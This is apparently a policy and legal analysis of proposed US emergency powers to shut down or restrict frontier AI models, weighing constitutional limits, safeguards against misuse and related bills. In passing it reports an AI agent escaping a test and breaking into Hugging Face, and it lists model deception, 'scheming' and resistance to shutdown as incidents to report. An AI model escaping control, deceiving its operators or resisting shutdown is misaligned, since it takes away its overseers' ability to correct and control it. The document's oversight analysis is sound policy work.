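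A shutdown does more lasting damage, because customers may not come back. Deletion of seized weights can't be reversed. A court would probably insist on a hearing before deletion unless even a stored copy was too dangerous to keep. Officials could usually avoid deleting the weights before a hearing by encrypting them and holding the key until the hearing was over.

A company might also object that the government had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in return for a water connection, though it asked others for 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue because officials need a rational reason to treat one person differently. An emergency order singles out a developer by design, and a rival's model may have the same fault. Mark and Scher expect most such claims to fail, but advise regulators to record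 the evidence that justified treating the developer differently.

### Free speech and prior restraint

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models or their outputs. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. They rely mainly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel protected the source code partly because programmers communicate through it, and distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding. Weights look more like object code, but a developer could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court can't separate function from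 expression as it might with other software.

Model outputs have a better claim to protection as speech. Mark and Scher think that people who write with a model keep their speech rights, as they would with any other tool, and that readers have a right to receive the resulting text. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own.

If the First Amendment applies, the result depends heavily on the government's reason for the order. A restriction aimed at particular subjects must pass strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the restriction is unrelated to subject matter, it only has to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used this easier test, and upheld a law that would shut down the app in the United States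 unless its Chinese owner sold it.

This creates an odd incentive to draft broader orders. If the Secretary of Commerce blocks only a model's answers about pathogens, the order may face strict scrutiny because it targets a subject. Shutting the whole model down because it has been hacking other computers would silence far more people, but that order may get the easier test because it targets conduct. The narrow order could still survive. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government forbid legal training for terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons would fit that precedent better than the more abstract danger of losing control of a model.

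An order to pause training raises a weak free-speech claim, since no user is yet reading the model's output. An order that also stopped engineers from publishing their methods would be much harder to defend. The government's power to seize model weights is less certain. *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), which barred officials from seizing an adult bookstore's stock before a court had found it obscene, is relevant only if weights count as protected expression rather than just machine instructions.

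A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish a direct ban on publication from a licensing system. To ban publication, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a test from the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Courts can uphold a licensing system if it has clear standards, quick decisions, access to the courts, and a burden of proof on the government.

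An order forbidding a developer to publish open weights would come closest to a direct ban on speech. The nearest example is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer could argue that AI's destructive power, unlike the bomb's, has not yet been demonstrated.

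Mark and Scher studied licensing and research secrecy rather than emergency orders, but a court might well apply the safeguards for licensing to an emergency shutdown. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, which would help it meet those safeguards. Its bar on ordinary review of provisional orders would count against it, and the government would have to rely on the constitutional exception to show that developers can reach a judge quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act allows court review sooner, but it has no clause placing the burden on the Secretary, and "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" is not a very clear standard.

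#### Duffield's charge

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" when it appeared in 2024. Mowshowitz complained in reply, without addressing the constitutional point, that libertarian critics "cry wolf all the time", though he granted that their warnings are useful and often point to real problems. He wanted someone to sort bills into those courts would throw out, those that were doubtful and those that were legal but unworkable, preferably with probabilities.

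Mark and Scher's study, published the following year, comes closer to that. They think a licensing system for frontier models could survive with the right safeguards, so "abjectly" seems too strong. RAAIA does offer appeals and access to the courts. But licensing laws fail when they leave too much to an official's discretion, and Mowshowitz's own reading supports Duffield on this point. He found that the permit criteria were mostly unspecified and that officials would score an applicant's "reputation", which he feared could be used to refuse Elon Musk a permit. The general moratorium is even riskier, since Mark and Scher warn that outright bans on development come close to direct prior restraints.

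### Compensation for weights and lost revenue

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher warn that money invested in a model might trigger this clause, but they leave the analysis to others. The main distinction is between taking property and restricting its use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. For restrictions, courts usually follow *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

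The government probably wouldn't owe a developer compensation for ordering a pause in training. During the Second World War, it closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful work, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that this wasn't a taking that required compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month building moratorium didn't automatically require compensation either.

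The same cases would make it hard for a developer to recover revenue lost in a shutdown. The developer of a model that earned $2 billion a year would lose about $493 million in revenue during a 90-day order, but it would still own the model and could sell access again afterwards. An order with no end date would give the developer a stronger claim, especially if the model became obsolete while it was off. The government could respond that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

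Customers would have an even weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output and left a buyer without the steel it had contracted for. The buyer got no compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A hospital that lost access to a suspended model would face the same problem. RAIA's promise of compensation for innocent parties would give such customers more than the Constitution does. Neither House bill includes a similar promise.

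The government is more likely to owe compensation if it seizes model weights. Weights are usually trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. If officials copied the weights only to investigate an incident, the developer would keep the original and might lose little. If they gave the copy to a competitor, they would destroy the secrecy that made the weights valuable. If an intelligence agency used the model for its own hacking, that would look like an ordinary taking for public use, however good the reason for the original seizure.

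Deleting an AI model could cost the government less than seizing it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had cedar trees cut down to protect nearby apple orchards from a disease, and the Supreme Court didn't require the state to pay for the trees' value. Officials who deleted a model could argue that the same rule applies, but they would have to show that the model was dangerous. The Takings Clause would rarely stop a seizure, because a company that can sue for payment afterwards normally can't get an order blocking the taking.

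### How clearly Congress must speak

Congress can give an official discretion, but under *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide that discretion. The standard is low. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935, and it applied the same test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Both House bills should meet it easily. Even RAAIA's "national security risk" probably would, though some justices want a stricter rule. If those justices prevailed, the numerical thresholds in the House bills would be safer than RAAIA's phrase.

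A second rule, the major questions doctrine, is a greater obstacle for officials who rely on older laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The case concerned a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt the doctrine would apply to AI licensing. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor basis for restricting models because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things the country needs.

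In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues thought that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation, though they found several older statutes promising for parts of the job. A more sceptical analysis in Lawfare argued that the president would have to stretch the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act to order companies to submit models for review, and that courts would probably reject either reading.

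Express wording solves this problem only for the measures it covers. The FRONTIER Act explicitly mentions development, so the Secretary of Commerce could cite it as clear authority for a training pause. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention training, and the doctrine gives judges another reason not to read a power to pause it into the words "may include".

Neither House bill mentions seizing model weights. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power. If Congress passed an AI emergency law whose list of measures omitted seizure, a president who seized a model anyway would face the same objection.

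RAAIA tries to settle the matter in advance. One clause declares that Congress intends the agency to use "any and all of the methods described in this Act" and tells courts to interpret the law broadly. This should work for the measures that the model law lists, such as taking weights or declaring a moratorium. It would do less for the power to take "any other actions", since a court could still ask whether Congress had clearly approved the particular action. (The next clause protects emergency powers "granted by Section 11", which by Mowshowitz's account is the section on permit appeals. The emergency powers are in section 16.)

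An agency with clear authority must still follow the ordinary procedure for making rules. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security only 90 days to issue the rule on shutdown capability and the updated definitions. By Mark and Scher's figures, White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 after it, and the comment period adds 30 to 60 days, for a total of up to 240. They note that a short statutory deadline can imply an exemption from White House review, which might leave just enough time for comments.

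If the Secretary also skipped public comment, the government would have to show "good cause", an exception the D.C. Circuit interprets narrowly. Losing that argument wouldn't cancel the emergency power, because the statute has its own definitions. But a company covered only by the rule's updated definitions could escape an order by getting the rule struck down.

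## Safeguards against misuse

An official can misuse an emergency power over AI either by using it wrongly or by failing to use it when needed. A Secretary might shut down a model because its developer had criticised the president, or leave a dangerous model running because its developer was an ally. A court can lift a wrongful order, but it can do little when an official fails to issue a necessary one.

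High thresholds for emergency action, expiry dates and prompt hearings protect companies that officials disfavour. They do not stop officials from sparing a company they favour, and a high threshold gives a reluctant official an excuse not to act. Preventing inaction requires other safeguards, such as a duty to act, an outsider who can raise the alarm, or a record of the dangers the official did not act on.

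Both House bills say that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so neither requires one. Someone harmed by a delay in issuing one would struggle to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce a law.

### Reasons, reports and secrecy

| Check outside the courts | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Mainly guards against |
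|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | None before an order | Full reasons for a final order, a preliminary basis for a provisional one | Wrongful action |
| Published methods | None | Binding if the Secretary has published any | Both |
| Notice to Congress | After an order, with no deadline | Within three days of an order | Wrongful action |
| Regular reports | None | Every six months | Wrongful action |
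| Publication | None required | Final orders, renewals and rescissions | Both |
| Outside warnings | None | Assessors must refer imminent risks | Inaction |

Under the FRONTIER Act, notice of an order goes to the Senate and House Judiciary committees, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The notice includes the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. The committees must also be told within seven days when an order ends. Members would know quickly if the Secretary had acted against a company that was in a dispute with the president. They could hold hearings, but to overturn the order Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

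The public would learn less, because the Secretary doesn't have to publish a provisional order. A model could be offline for 45 days without any official explanation, though the emergency section doesn't stop the company from announcing the order. The duty to publish rescissions is more useful against favouritism, because the Secretary would have to explain in public why a friendly company got its model back early.

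Some of the most important decisions might never become orders, because a developer may agree to changes when the Secretary warns it that an order is coming. Congress would then get no three-day notice. Such an agreement may be the best outcome for everyone, but a Secretary could also use the threat of an order to extract a concession from one company, or accept a weak fix from another. The six-monthly report must cover "the exercise of authority under this section", which might include these warnings, but the bill's list of required contents doesn't mention them.

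Published methods would help outsiders check whether the Secretary had treated two similar models alike. But the Secretary could change the methods shortly before making a finding, and Congress might not learn of the change until the next six-monthly report.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress only when the Secretary issues an order. Companies must report every covered incident to the department, but the bill exempts the nonpublic information they submit from federal, state, local and tribal disclosure laws. Secrecy makes sense because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. But if companies reported 50 incidents in a year and the Secretary issued an order over one of them, Congress would receive one report and would have to know to ask about the other 49. A yearly list for Congress of each incident and the department's response would make both kinds of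 misuse easier to spot.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires an audit after an order to check whether the company obeyed. The audit wouldn't help prevent misuse because it doesn't check whether the Secretary had good grounds for the order.

The FRONTIER Act guards better against inaction because it requires private assessors to warn the Secretary of imminent risks, though the Secretary doesn't have to respond. State attorneys general can opt in to receive assessors' reports and referrals, so officials from another party might see what the Secretary had ignored. It is unclear whether they would also receive warnings of imminent risk, since the clause on those warnings mentions only the Secretary. The attorneys general could sue a developer for breaking the assessment rules, but they couldn't issue an emergency order.

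### Checks that the House bills leave out

Neither House bill requires a vote of Congress, gives an inspector general a role, or provides for an independent panel to review an order. Both require consultation, but only with officials who serve the same president. These officials may catch a technical mistake but are less likely to resist an order issued for political reasons.

Congress could add a few lines to the FRONTIER Act to give the Comptroller General and the Act's expert panels a role in reviewing emergency orders. The Act already directs the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the market for private assessors and on their independence from the AI industry. It also provides for the expert panels to advise on the assessors' licences.

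Existing law would let the inspectors general of the Commerce and Homeland Security departments investigate an order. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

If an independent panel could block orders, a president might replace its members. Congress designed the Consumer Product Safety Commission to have five members, with no more than three from one party. President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out while their lawsuit continued. An advisory panel would be less of a target, and it wouldn't delay the first response because it could publish its opinion while a provisional order was in effect.

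RAAIA requires a vote of Congress only to extend an emergency beyond a year, and relies more on rules about the officials themselves. Its ban on owning AI stocks and its restrictions on moving between the agency and the frontier laboratories would make it harder for an administrator to protect a company for money, but wouldn't stop an administrator from protecting a political ally. They also cover the agency's senior staff but not the president, who would hold the strongest emergency powers. The House bills have no such rules, though federal criminal law already bars cabinet secretaries from handling matters in which they have a financial interest.

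RAAIA would also place an officer inside the agency to represent the public interest. That officer could press a reluctant administrator to act, and few of the other safeguards provide a way to do that. But the officer would depend on the agency's leaders to listen, and nobody inside the agency could compel a president to declare an emergency.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Critics of a shutdown power have in mind a case that began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

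On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. The Defense Department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive a determination dated March 3 until March 19.

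Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

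A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation and, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed it as ongoing in November.

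Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about whether the government, in the same dispute, had punished a critic or protected its own systems. A company that suspected a political motive behind an emergency order would have to win the same argument. Under both House bills, its case would go to the D.C. Circuit, directly or on appeal.

The designation is imperfect evidence about emergency orders. Anthropic lost federal customers and, by its own account, billions of dollars in business, but everyone else could still use Claude. A government also has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to switch off a product for the whole country. The case does show that this administration was willing to use a national-security power against a company it was quarrelling with, on evidence that one federal judge found thin.

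The FRONTIER Act wouldn't have prevented the designation, because its "exclusive means" clause applies only to catastrophic risk and the Pentagon's stated concern was the reliability of military systems. The AI Kill Switch Act might even worsen the dispute. It would require Anthropic to maintain the means to cut off any user, and the Pentagon told the court it feared something close to a sudden cut-off.

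### The power-grab objection

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* tied Lieu and Moran's bill to this quarrel. The bill would give the switch to an administration that had branded Anthropic "radical left", and critics feared the power could become a political weapon. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, claimed in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

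An order requires a covered incident, but even trivial concealment can count as one, so a Secretary could act against one company and ignore the same behaviour in a rival's model.

The essay in CyberScoop objects that the bill gives CISA "far too much discretion" to decide what counts as a frontier risk. The complaint is fair for the yearly update of the definitions, which the Secretary could use to bring one company under the bill or release another. But that change would require a public rule, so a definition tailored to a single company would be hard to hide.

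The distrust extends beyond conservatives. In the California case, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of a group that included the libertarian Cato Institute, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the technology industry association Chamber of Progress.

Klaassen and Frazier put the choice of decision-maker first, and "if anyone" in their title leaves open the possibility that nobody should have the power. Naming one cabinet secretary, as each House bill does, makes clear who is to blame for a bad order, but the president could dismiss that secretary for refusing to give one.

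Supporters reply that an unwritten emergency power is worse than an explicit one. Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and cites the June export-control order against Anthropic as an example of officials improvising.

Lieu's argument fits the FRONTIER Act better than his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no "exclusive means" clause. A hostile administration could therefore use the new power or any existing one. Lieu also describes a sequence in which officials restrict a model first and shut it down "only when nothing less will do". The bill requires a proportionate response but doesn't require the Secretary to try, or even consider, a milder measure. Writing Lieu's sequence into the bill would make a punitive shutdown easier to challenge.

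Lieu cites polling in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to turn their systems off. As he describes it, the question was about the companies' technical capability, so a voter could support the requirement and still not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control the off switch.

### Whether legal limits hold in an emergency

The supporters' reply depends on officials respecting written limits when they are frightened or angry. Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, have long argued that they mostly won't. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they urged courts and legislatures to defer to the executive during emergencies because it has better information and can act faster. They added that judges have no special ability to tell justified measures from excessive ones.

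*The Executive Unbound* (2011) extended the argument to the whole modern presidency. Posner and Vermeule wrote that statutes meant to restrain presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, have largely failed, and that the effective restraints are elections and public opinion. A president who needs the public's trust will accept some limits voluntarily, for example by appointing people from the other party or by disclosing more than the law requires. In a 2009 article, Vermeule described "grey holes" in administrative law, where judges appear to review an emergency decision but apply a standard such as "arbitrary" so lightly that the government nearly always wins.

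Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, answered them in *Law and the President* (2012), arguing that they had separated law from politics too sharply, because breaking the law is itself politically damaging. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, offered a different kind of evidence in *Power and Constraint* (2012), describing how courts, journalists, government lawyers and inspectors general forced changes in counterterrorism policy after 2001. The CIA's own inspector general, for instance, investigated its interrogation programme.

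The events of 2026 partly support each side. Commerce lifted its June order before any court had ruled on it, and the D.C. Circuit's acceptance of what the Pentagon "reasonably feared" looks much like one of Vermeule's grey holes. But Judge Lin stopped a government-wide ban, which politics had not done, while the president who had imposed it was still in office and still hostile to the company. Her case didn't involve a model that was attacking anything, though, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would rule the day after a major cyberattack.

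Whichever side of the dispute is right, Congress has reason to require prompt publication, because voters can't punish an abuse they don't know about. Publication matters more than a carefully worded trigger if Posner and Vermeule are right, but if Pildes is right, precise wording matters too, since the public can more easily recognise a breach of a "10 deaths" trigger than of a "material risk" one.

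Neither theory offers much protection against inaction. Public pressure might help while people are worried, and Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. But voters can press an official to act on a particular model only if they know about the danger. A Secretary of Commerce who set aside an assessor's warning would not violate the FRONTIER Act, and the public might not learn of the warning until after the model had caused a disaster.

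## Federal bills that prepare for an AI crisis without a shutdown power

Several bills in Congress would help officials learn about AI dangers and respond to them well, without letting anyone switch a model off. They would give the government incident reports, results from its own tests, plans for protecting models, or standards for controlling AI agents. Rep. Lieu's office noted that the July break-in at Hugging Face had increased pressure for mandatory incident reports and for testing before release. So far Congress has enacted only some planning and security provisions, all in the annual defence bill.

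### Incident reports

Nathaniel Moran, who later co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, in the U.S. House on June 25. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide by regulation which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It could base thresholds on a model's capabilities rather than on computing power, so the duty could apply to a small but dangerous model that neither House emergency bill would cover.

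Developers would have seven days to report an incident once they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had happened. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown or deceiving its operators, and the theft of a model's weights. Developers would also have to report dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, even if the model has never used them. Near misses count too, if only luck prevented the harm. For example, a developer would probably have to file a report if a model gave a user a workable recipe for a pathogen but the user lacked the skill to follow it.

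The bill excludes misbehaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but only if the model isn't in production and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly in ordinary use. OpenAI designed its July test to provoke hacking but not an escape, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable.

Seven days is a long time to wait for a report in a live emergency; OpenAI's models were loose for only four. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing risks, but the bill doesn't specify how much faster. After receiving such a report, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform four congressional leaders and six committee chairs, compared with 30 days for other reports. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a release from Moran's office, the 48-hour rule covers evidence that a model can improve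 itself autonomously. Under the bill's text, that evidence would qualify only if it presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

To encourage candour, the bill would bar the government from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, or as a basis for regulating or penalising that company. Officials could still use the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk". If Congress also passed an emergency power, officials could probably base an order on a report, and companies would again have a reason to interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

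A company that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could order it to produce missing records but couldn't order it to stop running the model.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for advanced AI (AGORA, 2025).

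The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, including one with a higher or lower threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part from the time the developer took steps to start training. On request, the developer would have to give the Secretary whatever was needed for the programme, which could include the code, training data and model weights.

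Access to the weights would let the government test a model much more deeply than it could by typing questions into a finished product. Testers could retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and see what it could do without them, or examine its internal activity for signs that it was hiding an ability. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and the bill has no rules on how the department must store the weights, who else in government may use them, or when it must delete them.

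The department would test how likely "adverse AI incidents" are. These include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which the bill defines as behaviour that deceives a system's designers or operators. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which laboratory tests are unlikely to predict.

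A developer that refused to take part, or withheld requested material, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike the other bills, which cap their fines, this one sets only a minimum. A month's refusal would cost at least $30 million, which could ruin a start-up. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine is less than 1 percent of a day's revenue.

#### A condition on release

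S. 2938 would also bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they were complying with these duties. This is an unusually weak form of licensing because developers must take part in testing but can deploy the system whatever the results. If the department reported that a model could help terrorists make a nerve agent, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it the next day.

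It applies without any finding of danger and gives the Secretary no new power when a danger appears, so it isn't an emergency power. If a released model began attacking hospital networks, the Secretary could request more information about it but couldn't order the developer to shut it down.

The bill comes closest to a shutdown power in its definition of "deploy", which includes providing access to a system. Under this definition, a developer that stopped cooperating might have to withdraw a model already on sale. The Secretary could exploit this by making repeated requests until the developer fell behind, though each request would have to be necessary for the testing programme. A developer that kept cooperating could continue selling its model even if the model were dangerous.

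The bill's bar on deployment has no delayed start date, but the department has 90 days to create the programme. Read literally, the bill could block every new release until the programme exists, though a court would more likely hold that nobody has to join before then.

#### The plan for Congress

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. It would recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and address whether a new agency was needed. It would also have to set out options for "scenarios of imminent concern identified through testing", which could include an emergency power. Separately, the programme would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

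The bill would postpone the decision about emergency authority until there was evidence to base it on. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the plan would be due on February 24, 2028, and Congress would then have to pass another statute. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, warned that testing before release "is not enough" and urged lawmakers to add reporting on problems that appear afterward. Users find jailbreaks that testers missed, and developers keep changing their models after release. S. 2938 has no standing system for reporting incidents, so Moran's bill would complement it.

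### The 2024 bill that could block a release

An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have let the government act on a bad test result. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The bill would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Its threshold was also 10²⁶ operations, but it covered only models that were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or hacking. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review them, and could have prohibited deployment if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear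 or cyber risks.

The test would have measured the extra danger from the model. The office would first have estimated what a person could do without any frontier model, and then how much more they could do with one. Information already in textbooks would therefore not have counted against a model.

A developer that received a prohibition could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days allowed for each. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

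Even so, S. 5616 wouldn't have created an emergency power. A review could begin only after a developer gave notice that it wanted to deploy a model, and the bill had no procedure for reopening a review if a danger emerged later. It also didn't expressly require developers to wait for the result before deploying, although the Secretary could have required this through a rule on timing.

The office proposed in Romney's Senate bill could have stopped a release but couldn't have required tests for loss of control or deception. The other Senate bill, S. 2938, would let the Energy Department test for both but not stop a release because of the results.

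Romney's bill would also have required owners to report any data center with a maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of that speed, a data center could train a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in 29 days. From these reports, officials would have known where the largest AI computers were and which operators to call in an emergency.

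A more modest bill, H.R. 9363, has advanced further than either. It would establish a federal center for AI research and evaluation, and the House Science Committee approved it a week after its introduction in June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

### Standards for AI agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations whose networks AI agents use. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they were introducing it on September 3, but Gottheimer's office dates the introduction to September 9.

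According to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to include these safeguards when they buy and use agents. The standards would serve as guidance for other organisations. The release gives no deadline for writing the standards.

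An organisation that could revoke an agent's access could protect itself without the developer's cooperation or a federal order. This would help against a stolen or open-weight model, which an order to the original developer can't stop. An intruding agent wouldn't register itself, but it would be easier to spot on a network with a complete list of authorised agents. Revoking its access to one network wouldn't stop it from attacking others.

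### Plans for protecting model weights

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919, addresses the theft of AI technology, another danger that a shutdown order does little about. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced it in June 2025 with three colleagues from both parties. As reproduced in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), the bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a "playbook" for protecting the most dangerous AI technology from foreign governments and other well-funded thieves. The NSA would send Congress a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill. The Senate version would allow six months for the first report and a year for the final one, according to MeriTalk.

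In the House version, the NSA would also have to consider whether any level of security would require the government's "substantial involvement" in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would describe a hypothetical project, with emergency response plans, to build such systems in a secure government facility. But under the bill, the clause on government involvement doesn't authorise any regulation or enforcement.

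Congress enacted a narrower provision on the same subject in December 2025, as section 6601 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states, and to identify weaknesses that would expose it to theft or sabotage. The agency may work with companies, but only if they agree. The section does not specify when the government should step in or set a deadline for the guidance.

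### The defence authorization acts

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach to it proposals that might not pass alone. Kraus (2026), formerly of the Center for AI Policy, found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened this way.

Section 1535 of the 2026 act comes closest to crisis planning. It created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones (bill text quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee must forecast how AI will develop, study the threats and propose ways to counter them. It must also write a policy for using advanced AI in the military and reducing the risks. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

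Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned in *The NDAA* that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise". It has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet quarterly, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. They found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set it up, though the deadline was April 1.

Section 1533 of the act requires the Pentagon to develop a common method for assessing the AI models it uses. The method isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, although some of the most powerful might have only a few users. Pentagon policy may also favor speed over caution. Kraus quotes the department's AI strategy, which states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the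 risks of imperfect alignment".

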